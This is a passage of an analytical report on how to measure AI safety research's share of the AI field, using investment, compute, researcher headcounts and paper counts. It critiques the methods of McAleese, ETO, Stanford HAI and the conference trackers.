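Quid's investment figures leave out the capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which was larger in 2025 than all private AI investment. The four companies spent $410 billion on capital projects that year and planned about $725 billion for 2026, a rise of 77%, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results, reported by Tom's Hardware (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon has since raised its part of the 2026 plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune (2026) in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*.

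Capital expenditure shows how much physical capacity the largest companies are building. As a measure of AI, it wrongly includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and it leaves out researchers' pay and the spending of smaller companies. Data centres also last for years, so a year's capital expenditure is a poor guide to how much computing researchers used that year.

Adding capital expenditure to Quid's totals would count some money twice. Money that investors give an AI company counts as private investment, and it could count again as capital expenditure when the company pays a cloud provider for computing and the provider spends part of that income on new data centres. Epoch AI's estimates, which Stanford HAI charts, put OpenAI's spending on computing at $16.3 billion in 2025, about half of it for research and development. That half is much closer to a research budget than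 Quid's totals or capital expenditure.

According to the heading of a Citi Research chart reproduced by Stanford HAI, the annual capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies has more than doubled since the release of ChatGPT. The chart includes Oracle, so it shouldn't be joined to a series for the four companies above. Stanford HAI also puts Google's capital expenditure above $150 billion in 2025, which would be more than a third of the $410 billion total. The Google figure needs to be checked against the company's accounts before it is used.

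### Training compute

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, reflects the scale of the largest systems, which the other measures miss. It has also grown far more than they have. Stanford HAI reports that the compute used for notable models has risen by several orders of magnitude. But training compute leaves out research that needs few chips, including much of the theory and many studies of existing models.

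Leading companies no longer disclose how much compute they used to train their main models, so recent figures are estimates. Epoch AI calculates them from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the size of the model and its training data. Where neither is possible, it infers compute from how well the model does on benchmarks. Estimates based on benchmarks can't serve as independent evidence that more compute produced a more capable model.

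The set of models also changes. Stanford HAI's full chapter lists 50 notable US models for 2025, while the web summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), lists 59. Epoch AI keeps adding both new and older models to its database, which may explain the difference. Anyone using these data should keep a dated copy.

The world's total AI computing capacity is a related measure, but it includes chips that run finished models for customers. Stanford HAI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Growth calculated from the chart's first point, 0.05 million in early 2022, would be about 4.7-fold a year. Early data in a series are often incomplete, so the 3.3-fold rate is safer to use.

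Compute is a sensible measure of the AI field's size only when safety work is also measured in compute. For example, a laboratory could report what percentage of its research computing went to safety experiments. Dividing the number of safety papers by the number of chips gives a figure that means very little and falls almost every year.

### Matching the numerator and the denominator

Most of these problems become manageable if the two halves of the fraction measure the same thing. The matching rule is to compare like with like, and it comes down to four checks:

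- Research belongs with research. Safety grants pay largely for research, whereas private investment also pays for sales and data centres. The closest match for safety grants would be spending on AI research.
- An annual flow belongs with an annual flow, and a stock with a stock. Investment raised in 2025 should go with grants made in 2025.
- Both halves need the same geography. Zeki's count of AI authors and inventors excludes China, so the safety researchers counted against it should exclude China too.
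- Both halves need the same scope and, if possible, the same database. If the numerator includes preprints, the denominator should include them, and the same goes for workshop papers and for work in languages other than English.

The fourth check catches the least obvious errors. Stanford HAI counts responsible-AI papers at six conferences, including AIES and FAccT, which are devoted to ethics, fairness and similar subjects. Dividing that count by the number of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS alone would include AIES and FAccT papers in the numerator but not in the denominator.

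Mixing databases can distort the comparison just as much. Between 2017 and 2022, safety articles in ETO's data grew by 315% and AI articles by 121%, so safety's share rose about 1.9-fold. Comparing ETO's safety growth with Stanford HAI's average growth in AI publications would instead give a 2.7-fold rise, with the difference due entirely to the change of denominator.

### One safety series, several answers

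Suppose, as an invented example, that safety papers and safety funding both triple between 2019 and 2025. Safety's new share of the AI field, as a multiple of its old share, is then 3 divided by the growth factor of the measure used for the field's size.

Safety funding triples from $50 million to $150 million, while corporate AI investment grows by a factor of 5.63, from $103.3 billion to $581.7 billion. Safety funding therefore falls from 0.048% of corporate AI investment to 0.026%, so its share is 0.53 times what it was.

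| Denominator | Growth, 2019 to 2025 | Safety's new share ÷ old share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, at Stanford HAI's average rate | 1.7-fold | 1.81 | Rises |
| AI publications, at ETO's 2017–2022 rate | 2.6-fold | 1.16 | Rises |
| Main-conference papers, at the rate implied by *Whose Safety?* | 3.7-fold | 0.82 | Falls |
| Corporate investment | 5.6-fold | 0.53 | Falls |
| Private investment | 5.9-fold | 0.51 | Falls |

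The two investment rows use published totals for 2019 and 2025. The other three are estimates that extend average growth rates from slightly different years. The conference row is the least certain, but the rounded shares in *Whose Safety?* imply growth of at least about 3.2-fold over six years, and even at that minimum safety's share would fall a little.

The same tripling therefore raises safety's share of the AI literature by 81% but roughly halves its size relative to AI investment. Both results can be correct, so a writer can cite the first to argue that safety is gaining ground or the second to argue that it is neglected.

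If a denominator has no published 2019 figure, its 2025 value can still be used to calculate a break-even value. Because safety tripled, its share would be unchanged if the denominator in 2019 was a third of its 2025 value. For conference attendance, that is about 33,700 people. Safety's share rose if more people than that attended the same conferences in 2019, and fell if fewer did. For the capital expenditure of the four cloud companies, the break-even value is about $137 billion.

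The choice of years can reverse the result even with a single denominator. Corporate investment in 2024 was 2.45 times its 2019 level, so if safety funding had tripled over the same period, its share of investment would have risen by 22%. If the tripling had taken until 2025, the share would have fallen by 47%. Corporate investment grew only 1.6-fold between its 2021 peak and 2025, so a tripling of safety funding over those years would have raised the share by 86%. Anyone quoting a share of investment should give the whole run of years, or at least show the result for a second starting year.

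## Counting safety researchers among AI researchers

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, so most headcounts go back to two lists compiled by Stephen McAleese. His *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, from September 2022, counted about 300 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as governance and policy. Three years later, his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 and 500, respectively.

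Both counts are meant to cover AI safety (narrow). The 2022 post defines its subject as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, and excludes bias and self-driving car safety.

### How McAleese built the two lists

For the 2022 count, McAleese listed every organisation he knew of that worked on AI safety and estimated how many full-time researchers each had. He trusted staff pages most, then what people at the organisation told him, then the names on publications and forum posts, and LinkedIn least. He gave each estimate a lower and an upper bound. The technical estimates add up to 277 (range 99 to 558) and the non-technical ones to 86 (range 41 to 203). He got the ranges by adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds, which makes them too wide if some estimates are too high and others too low. The ranges also don't allow for organisations he hadn't heard of.

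For the 2025 count, he found organisations by searching the web and using Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and writes up what it finds. He then took staff numbers from team pages on their websites, LinkedIn and published work, and he calls the final figure for each organisation "an intuitive guess". He gives no ranges this time.

The post lists 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, 604 of them at organisations still active in 2025. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs), Anthropic (40) and METR (31), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The non-technical table has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs, led by the European AI Office (50) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, known as GovAI (40). The text of the LessWrong version gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

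McAleese then plotted the number of FTEs in each year from 2010 to 2025. An exponential curve growing 21% a year best fitted the technical FTEs. He fitted a straight line to the non-technical FTEs and reported growth of roughly 30% a year. Percentage growth falls over time on a straight line, so the 30% must be some kind of average.

### People the lists miss or miscount

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university group in Berkeley, objected that McAleese's count of people at AI safety organisations leaves out many people who work on AI safety. Many academics do safety research in departments that would not call themselves AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language-model researcher who divides her time between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods and is not in his data.

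The number of researchers left out could be large, since only 150 of the conference tracker's 954 safety papers from 2026 had a confirmed link to the safety community. Some of the other 804 probably come from people who write one safety paper and move on, but it's unlikely that all of them do.

The same commenter pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. The technical list has one group at a Chinese university, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs.

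Commenters also disputed the numbers for organisations that are on the list:

- CHAI has 10 FTEs in the 2025 table. The commenter who works there put the technical staff at about 18. The 2022 count had given it 25, so the apparent collapse of CHAI is mostly measurement error.
- Google DeepMind has 30, and a commenter on the LessWrong version thought its safety team had more than 40 people.
- The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge has 25. One of its staff said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to risks from very advanced AI.
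- Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. McAleese called this a mistake, and the LessWrong table now has a single entry of 30.

The corrections mostly raise the counts for technical groups, but the one for a policy institute lowers its count. This fits the way the two lists are made, since it is easy to overlook technical researchers outside safety organisations and to count everyone at a policy institute with wide interests.

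The 2022 list has a row called "Other" for independent researchers, students and people on training programmes, which accounts for 80 of its 277 technical FTEs. The 2025 list, which totals 604, has no such row, though it lists two individuals by name. Comparing the two totals therefore means comparing a count that includes independents with one that mostly leaves them out.

It is possible to take the 2025 technical total apart by comparing the two tables row by row:

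| Where the 604 technical FTEs of 2025 work | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Organisations already on the 2022 technical list | 223 |
| Organisations that existed by 2022 but were not on that list | 143 |
| Organisations founded since 2022 | 238 |

The organisations on the 2022 list had 197 FTEs that year and together grew by only 13% in three years. Four of them had closed or dropped out of the technical list. The 238 people at new organisations are real growth, except for any who moved from older ones. The 143 in the middle row are mainly people McAleese missed the first time, such as those at Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which he dates to 2018.

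This makes the growth rate between the two counts very uncertain. Going from 277 to 604 in three years is 30% a year. Leaving out the "Other" row lowers the 2022 figure to 197 and raises the rate to 45% a year. Adding the 143 overlooked people to the 2022 figure, at their present strength, raises it to 420 and lowers the rate to 13% a year. The 13% rate is too low, since some of those groups must have been smaller in 2022, and the 45% rate is too high, but the data don't show where between them the true rate lies.

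The non-technical total is even less comparable between years. At least 128 of its 489 FTEs work at organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's list, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which study the effects of AI on society in general. The definition seems to have widened between the counts, so the fivefold rise from 100 to 500 isn't a reliable measure of growth.

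### Carrying today's staff back to the founding year

The 21% growth rate has a separate problem. McAleese had a staff estimate only for 2025 but needed a series going back to 2010, so his model gives every organisation its 2025 staff from the day it was founded. A LessWrong commenter, who remembered at most 30 people doing such research in 2015, said the model's figure of about 50 FTEs for that year was too high. McAleese agreed and gave this assumption as the reason.

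Google DeepMind is the clearest case. The table lists it with 30 safety FTEs and a founding date of 2010, so the series has 30 people working on safety there in 2010, 2015 and 2025, with no growth. If its safety staff had instead grown linearly from one person in 2010, it would have had about 11 in 2015 and nearly tripled that number by 2025.

The same thing happens to the total. Five entries on the technical list date from 2015 or earlier, and they now have 56 staff combined. Assuming each grew in a straight line from one person, they had about 25 in 2015, which is close to what the commenter remembered. Reaching 604 over the decade takes growth of 27% a year from a starting count of 56, or 37% a year from 25.

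Direct evidence contradicts the assumption of flat headcounts. McAleese's 2022 post lists 15 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, but his 2025 series lists 40 for every year since 2021. The 2025 table implies a total of 386 technical FTEs in 2022, compared with the 277 he counted at the time. On the non-technical side, GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 people in one year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, but McAleese's series would show no change.

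The method also flattens the most recent years, because it counts growth only from new organisations and misses hiring at existing ones in 2024 and 2025. When a reader noticed that the curve seemed to be levelling off, McAleese replied, correctly, that it was only September and the data didn't yet include some of the year's new organisations. But even a complete list of new organisations would leave out, for instance, everyone who joined the AI Security Institute after its first year.

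In 2022, McAleese used a more realistic rule, in which staff numbers rose in a straight line from zero, and got growth of 28% a year. He replaced it with a simpler rule in 2025. Both the 28% and the 21% depend mostly on founding dates and an assumption about staff numbers afterwards, so neither measures how fast people entered the field.

Another LessWrong commenter noticed that each new edition raised the figures for past years. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for that year was more than 100. The commenter argued that if people are usually found some years after they start, the current count is probably too low by 50% to 100%. As McAleese pointed out, part of the revision comes from the change of staffing rule, so the argument overstates the shortfall. The 143 people at overlooked organisations suggest that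 the shortfall is still substantial.

### Other headcounts of safety researchers

McAleese's 2022 post also collected other people's earlier estimates, several of them from Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The table below lists these alongside later estimates. The first column of estimates covers only technical research, and the second covers everyone working on severe risks from AI, including policy staff and advocates.

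| Year | Technical research | Technical and non-technical work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | LessWrong commenter, from memory: at most 30 | |
| 2017 | Todd: about 30 | |
| 2020 | Vox: about 50 | |
| 2021 | A presentation: fewer than 100 | |
| 2022 | Todd: about 100. Two forum posts: 150, and 100 to 200. McAleese: 277 | McAleese: 363. 80,000 Hours: 300, later revised to 400 |
| 2025 | McAleese: 604 | McAleese: about 1,100. 80,000 Hours: a few thousand |
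| 2026 | | 80,000 Hours: a few thousand |

The estimates for 2022 differ by nearly a factor of three, although they cover roughly the same kind of work. This gap is as large as all the growth in the left-hand column from 2017 to 2021. Combining Todd's 30 for 2017 with McAleese's 277 for 2022 gives ninefold growth in five years, while Todd's own two figures give a little over threefold.

At the start of 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people worked in AI safety. In December it raised the estimate to 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000, and said this was because the estimate had improved, not because more people had joined. The 400 was an average of three methods, which gave 196, 267 and 580 for technical research alone. The first method relied on AI Watch, a public database of people and the positions they have held in AI safety. Of the 9,061 positions in a later copy of the database,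 6,172 have no end date, so it's often impossible to tell whether someone still holds a position or left years ago.

The estimate of "a few thousand" has less support. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* starts from the 2025 figure of 1,100, says this might be too low because it covers only organisations that call their work AI safety, and gives the higher estimate without a calculation. It adds that not all of these people focus on AI systems seeking power. A September 2026 version of 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* repeats the estimate on the same basis. It describes the 1,100 as people working on existential risks, which is doubtful because the list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute.

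In a reply to a reader, Todd wrote that he is "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" for misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend), based on his knowledge of the organisations in the field. He also said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with a strong record of accurate predictions, but that these hadn't been published.

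Estimates of thousands of contributors and about 1,100 FTEs could both be right if much of the work is part-time. To illustrate with invented averages, if the 804 conference papers from 2026 without a confirmed link had an average of four authors who appeared on no other paper, they would account for about 3,200 people. If each person spent a quarter of the year on the work, that would be about 800 FTEs.

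No full recount for 2026 seems to exist. The number of safety researchers is probably growing, because research fellowships in AI safety expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about four times McAleese's technical total for 2025. Many fellows are students, and nobody knows how many go on to work in the field. MATS, one of the most selective programmes, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 did.

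### How many AI researchers are there?

The denominator is harder to estimate than the numerator, and the available figures aren't close to each other:

| Source | Date | Number | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2017 | 300,000 | Active researchers worldwide: 200,000 employed in any industry and 100,000 still studying |
| Todd | 2022 | Over 100,000 | Researchers working on AI capabilities |
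| Stanford HAI | 2025 | About 523,000 | Authors and inventors of AI work in 21 countries, without China |
| Interface | 2025 | 1.6 million | A sample of the AI talent pool in 31 countries, from non-technical staff to deep-learning specialists |
| CSET | March 2026 | 519,000 | People in the United States who build AI systems |

Tencent's estimate of 300,000 comes from a white paper by the Chinese technology company, described in *Global ai talent shortfall tencent report* (2017). The same article mentions an independent laboratory's view that only 10,000 people in the world could lead a serious new AI project. The number of AI researchers in 2017 could therefore be put at 300,000 or 10,000, depending on whether the term covers anyone studying the subject or only those able to lead such a project.

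Todd gave his figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers in a remark on Twitter and did not explain how he arrived at it. McAleese thought it much too high. He would count only people who push forward the state of the art, which excludes most people who publish on machine learning.

*Technical Tiers* (2025), by the European policy think tank Interface, sorts people into non-technical roles, technical software development and advanced deep learning. Only people in the last group are likely to be doing anything comparable to technical safety research, but the 1.6 million is a sample of the talent pool that covers all three groups. Interface's *Talent in talent out* also covers just over 1.6 million people, and describes them all as technical AI professionals. China's domestic workforce is missing from this dataset too.

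The best-defined count covers only the United States. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted roles that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI, which includes designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling and deploying a system. This excludes people who only use AI tools at work or whose jobs AI may change. CSET trained a classifier to recognise the qualifying roles in job advertisements, and used a dataset of employee profiles to estimate the size of the workforce. Its estimate of about 519,000 is substantially smaller than earlier counts of the American AI workforce. Most of these people are engineers who would not call themselves researchers.

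The count for a single country depends heavily on the definition. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 authors and inventors in the United States, well under half of CSET's number. Only CSET counts engineers whose employers publish nothing, and only Stanford counts occasional authors from other professions, so neither group contains the other.

This probably also explains India's position. ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) reports Stanford's figure of 50,460 authors and inventors there, less than a quarter of the American number and barely more than Germany's 48,500. Interface, which looks at employment, names India and the United States as the dominant countries.

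*How much technical talent is there* (2026) looked for machine learning talent that papers would not reveal. It searched among 3 million employees of IT consultancies for people who could do technical AI research, partly in the hope that they might work on AI risk. It scored LinkedIn profiles with keyword filters and language models, then combined the scores in a statistical model. This method could in principle count safety researchers and all AI researchers from the same profiles, which none of the figures above allows.

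### The share in 2025

Dividing the safety headcounts by the AI headcounts gives the following:

| Pairing | Safety | AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 604 technical FTEs | 1.6 million people in the AI talent pool | 0.04% |
| Middle | 594 technical FTEs | 523,000 AI authors and inventors | 0.11% |
| High | 3,000 people | 100,000 capabilities researchers | 3% |

The highest figure is about 80 times the lowest. In the middle row, the safety number leaves out the 10 FTEs at Peking University because the Stanford data leave out China. That row is the closest to a fair comparison, since both of its numbers cover mainly people who produce research, but it still divides safety FTEs by a headcount of AI authors. If the average AI author spent a quarter of their time on AI research, the 523,000 authors would equal about 131,000 FTEs, and safety's share would be 0.45%.

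In the high row, 3,000 is one reading of "a few thousand". The 100,000 is three years older than the safety figure, and Todd gave it as a minimum. Capabilities research has grown since then, so 3% is too high even if 3,000 is right. At the other end, alignment researchers are compared with a talent pool that includes sales and project managers, which is too broad for a useful comparison.

A reasonable estimate is that between 0.1% and 1% of the world's AI researchers do technical safety work in the narrow sense. Within that range, 0.5% is as defensible as 0.1%. The share could be a good deal higher among people who train the most advanced models, depending on how frontier companies staff their safety teams.

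### Why the headcounts give no trend

None of these pairings can be tracked over time. The only worldwide AI headcounts before 2025 are Tencent's and Todd's, and putting them in sequence with Stanford's would mean that the number of AI researchers fell by two thirds between 2017 and 2022 and then rose fivefold. Two of the safety counts are by the same person, but they differ in what they include.

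Whether safety is gaining or losing share among AI researchers depends on how its growth is measured. A commenter on the 2025 post noted that capabilities research seemed to be growing by 30% to 40% a year, based on OpenAI's growth from about 300 to 3,000 employees since 2021 and a doubling of machine learning papers every two years. This is a rough guide at best, since OpenAI's staff includes its sales force. By comparison, McAleese's fitted rate of 21% a year for safety would mean that it was losing share quickly, while the 30% a year between his two totals would mean that it was roughly holding its share or losing a little. Leaving out the independent researchers gives 45%, which would mean a clear gain, and adding the overlooked organisations gives 13%, which would mean a steep loss.

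Growth of 2.2-fold in technical safety staff between 2022 and 2025 would have raised their share of AI researchers only if there were more than about 240,000 AI authors and inventors in 2022, counted in the same way as the 523,000 of 2025. Stanford's counts for earlier years might show whether there were. The growth in safety staff would still be uncertain, because the 2022 estimate ranged from 99 to 558, and the 2025 figure of 604 is only just above the top of that range.

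A usable trend needs one method applied to both groups at several dates. CSET has done this for AI development jobs, by running the same classifier over American job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026. It found about 1.6 million advertisements for these jobs, 331,445 of them in 2025. A second classifier could pick out the safety jobs among those advertisements. This would measure hiring in only one country and would miss most PhD students, but the definition would stay the same from year to year. It would be even simpler to ask the organisations on McAleese's list how many safety staff they had at the end of each year, and their answers would replace the assumption that most distorts his growth curve.

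## Counting safety papers among AI papers

Papers are easier to count than people. Each one has a date and a public record, so a single method can cover every year, and existing databases can provide the total number of AI papers for comparison. But the two most useful counts seem to contradict each other. ETO has twice estimated that safety makes up about 2% of AI research, while in the conference tracker's count, safety made up 8.3% of accepted papers in 2026, up from 0.3% in 2019.

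### ETO's count of all AI articles

ETO counts safety articles, broadly defined, over a six-year window that moves forward with each update. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives the figures for 2017–2022, and its later post, *Still a drop in the bucket*, gives those for 2018–2023. The worldwide figures for 2019–2024 can be calculated from ETO's totals by country.

| Window | Safety articles | Growth over the window | Share of AI articles | With US authors | With Chinese authors |
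|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 312% | About 2% | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (calculated) | 66% in the US, 365% in China | About 3% (calculated) | 21% | 12% |

ETO's country figures imply that about 56,000 safety articles were published worldwide in 2019–2024. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 of them, which ETO gives as 21% of the total. China's 6,772 articles, at 12%, lead to the same estimate. Because the percentages are rounded, the total could be from 55,000 to 57,500.

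ETO's corresponding page for AI as a whole lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors (25% of the total) and 261,681 with American authors (14%). The total is therefore between 1.80 and 1.88 million articles, and safety's share for 2019–2024 is between 2.9% and 3.2%.

Two other figures support the AI total. ETO's separate lists for the most-cited tenth of articles imply about 1.8 million AI articles and 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which would put the total just under 2 million.

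The rise from 2% to 3% is probably smaller than it looks. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017–2022, and the 30,000 safety articles are 2.5% of that, so the published 2% seems to be rounded down. The 2017–2022 and 2018–2023 windows also share five of their six years, so the two percentages could hardly differ by much even if safety's share of new articles were rising quickly.

ETO's growth figures imply that safety's share of AI articles rose 1.9-fold between 2017 and 2022. Assuming steady growth, the share rose from about 1.7% to about 3.2%, averaging 2.5% over the period. ETO's flat 2% figure is therefore consistent with a share that nearly doubled in five years.

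ETO also changed its database between editions. Its figures imply about 13,500 safety articles with American authors in 2018–2023 but only 11,829 in 2019–2024. The total should have risen, because the later window replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO says its recent improvements include more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which could explain the fall. Growth figures from a single edition are therefore more reliable for trends than totals compared across editions.

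The 2019–2024 edition allows that comparison for nine countries that appear in ETO's top ten for both safety and AI. The last column is the growth factor for safety divided by the growth factor for AI.

| Country | Safety growth, 2019–2024 | AI growth, 2019–2024 | Safety share of the country's AI articles | Change in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 4.5% | × 1.2 |
| China | 365% | 119% | 1.5% | × 2.1 |
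| Germany | 139% | 43% | 3.9% | × 1.7 |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 48% | 3.2% | × 1.5 |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% | × 5.1 |
| Canada | 137% | 43% | 3.4% | × 1.7 |
| France | 109% | 11% | 2.9% | × 1.9 |
| Italy | 176% | 70% | 2.5% | × 1.6 |
| Japan | 130% | 14% | 1.6% | × 2.0 |

Safety articles grew faster than AI articles in all nine countries. India's 1,481% growth partly reflects a small starting number, because steady growth at that rate would mean about 65 safety articles in 2019 and 1,000 in 2024.

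China and India publish more than a third of the world's AI articles, and they have the lowest safety shares in the table and the fastest growth in AI research. As their portion of the total grows, it pulls down the worldwide safety share, even though safety is gaining share within each country. The worldwide share can therefore rise more slowly than the shares of most countries.

The total number of AI papers is also an estimate. CSET researchers have described a method that trains a model on the subject tags authors choose when they post preprints, then uses it to find similar papers in other databases. Their model for all AI subjects together had a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%, so it would overstate the total by about 2% on similar data. For individual AI subjects, a combined score for precision and recall ranged from 0.59 to 0.86. Safety's share of one subfield, such as computer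 vision, could therefore be based on a much less reliable total than its share of AI as a whole.

### The yearly table for three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports results from a tracker in which a language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, using a narrow definition of safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
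|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| All years | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

The share of AI papers that are about safety rose 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the 2019 figure is based on only nine safety papers. If the language model had found five more that year, the rise would be 16-fold. The years 2020 to 2022 are a steadier baseline, with 105 safety papers among 13,341, or 0.8%, and the share has grown about tenfold from that level. Most of the increase came after 2023, and the largest relative jump was between 2023 and 2024, when the share nearly tripled.

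The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The share is still roughly comparable, since the tracker's makers found that safety has a similar share at all three conferences. But the 34% rise in the count, from 744 safety papers to 999, understates growth because it compares three conferences with two. ICLR and ICML together accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025, and at that year's share about 430 of them were on safety. The number of safety papers at those two conferences therefore more than doubled in a year.

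Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, so the conferences grew because researchers submitted more papers, not because standards loosened. However, the tracker does not count safety submissions. Reviewers may have become more willing to accept safety papers, in which case safety's share of submissions rose less than its share of accepted papers.

*Whose Safety?*, a second count covering ten venues, supports the table. It found that safety papers made up 0.5% of the total in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. For the three conferences in the tracker, its counts of accepted papers match the tracker's exactly in 2020, 2022 and 2023 and to within 1% in 2024 and 2025. The denominators are therefore sound, apart from an unexplained difference of about 300 papers in 2021.

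The agreement on the safety share is weaker evidence than it looks, because both projects used language models from the DeepSeek family and nearly the same four classes. Any blind spot in those models would affect both results. *Whose Safety?* tested for this by reclassifying samples of papers with Google's Gemma 4. With the samples weighted to match the full set of papers, the two models agreed in 98% of cases on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research.

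The models agreed less well on the next step, deciding whether safety or ethics was among a paper's main goals. They agreed on 85% of papers, but since most papers passed, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. The step removed almost a third of the papers that the first pass had labelled as safety, leaving 2,182 of 3,172. Safety's share for 2020–2025 is therefore 3.1% with the step and 4.6% without it. The trend is similar either way, because the stricter series is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the looser one each year.

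The two projects' results differ on which safety topic was largest in the early years. In the tracker, it was adversarial robustness in 2020–2022. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and similar work made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. One count has 26 papers and the other has 34, so classifying a few borderline papers differently is enough to change the order of topics.

### Why 2% and 8.3% can both be right

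The largest part of the gap between the 8.3% and ETO's 2% comes from the dates. The 8.3% is for 2026 alone, while ETO's 2% covers six years that ended in 2022 or 2023. Over 2019–2024, the window of ETO's latest edition, the tracker found 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9%, which is lower than ETO's share of about 3% for the same years.

| Count | Papers covered | Sense of safety | Share over earlier years | Latest year |
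|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | All English-language AI articles | Broad | About 3% (2019–2024) | – |
| Conference tracker | Three conferences | Narrow | 1.9% (2019–2024) | 8.3% (2026) |
| *Whose Safety?*, safety only | Ten venues | Narrow | 1.8% (2020–2024) | 6.4% (2025) |
| *Whose Safety?*, safety and ethics | Ten venues | Broader | 8.0% (2020–2024) | 12.4% (2025) |
| *Brainrot* | Three conferences and language-processing venues | Broad | 9% (2022) | About 12% (2025) |

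The two rows for *Whose Safety?* come from the same papers and the same classifier, so they differ only in how they define safety. Adding ethics papers, which cover fairness, privacy and accountability, raises the 2025 share from 6.4% to 12.4%. Between 2020 and 2025, the narrow share grew about 13-fold, while the combined share grew 2.4-fold, from 5.1%. Fairness research was already well established in 2020, so a count that includes it starts higher and grows more slowly.

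*Brainrot* gives similar results using keywords instead of a language model. Its largest safety topics were "information hazards" (mainly the accuracy of what models say) and discrimination and hate speech. It found far fewer papers on malicious uses such as cyberattacks or weapons, so a narrow count would exclude most of its 12%.

Researchers can also disagree widely about which papers count as safety for reasons other than fairness. *Whose Safety?* compared its labels with those of *Mind the Gap!*, a 2026 study by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller that also counted robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety. Of the 1,882 papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, *Whose Safety?* put only 27% in its own safety class, 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning, and the rest under ethics. Some papers in the last two groups used "safety" in a different sense, such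 as keeping a learning algorithm close to its training data.

A broad definition should produce a higher share than a narrow one, and ETO's share would be much higher than 3% if the definition were the only difference. A broad count at the leading conferences gives 8% to 12%. The remaining gap must come mostly from which AI papers are included in the total. ETO's 1.8 million articles include nearly 200,000 on AI in medicine, along with work on farming, finance and engineering from a wide range of journals. Most of those articles apply existing methods to a new problem and don't address safety.

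The leading conferences also concentrate on the kind of system safety researchers study. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on large language models for 2019–2024, about 7% of AI research. At the venues covered in *Brainrot*, papers on generative AI rose from 15% of the total in 2022 to about 50% in 2025. Narrow safety research is now mostly about language models, so its share is larger in any set of papers that is half about generative AI.

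Safety articles are also cited more often. In ETO's 2018–2023 data, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. If safety was 2% of the articles, it received about 3.5% of the citations. That could mean that safety work is unusually influential, or only that more of it appears in prominent venues, where papers of every kind get more citations.

ETO's figure is the better measure of how much of the world's published AI research tries to make systems reliable, fair and safe. The tracker's figure measures how much work on misalignment, misuse and the inner workings of advanced models appears at the leading machine learning conferences. Its makers recommend reading it that way because they think a large part of safety research appears elsewhere. Neither figure gives the share of all AI research that is about safety in this narrower sense, which is what many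 people have in mind when they quote either one.

### Preprints as a third measure

The natural place to measure safety's share of AI papers is arXiv, where most AI researchers post papers before or without peer review. A count of preprints would include papers that conferences rejected or never received, and it would not depend on how many papers conferences accept. No usable figure for safety's share of AI preprints seems to exist yet. The tracker's website has an arXiv trend line, but its makers label it experimental and list a proper extension to preprints as future work.

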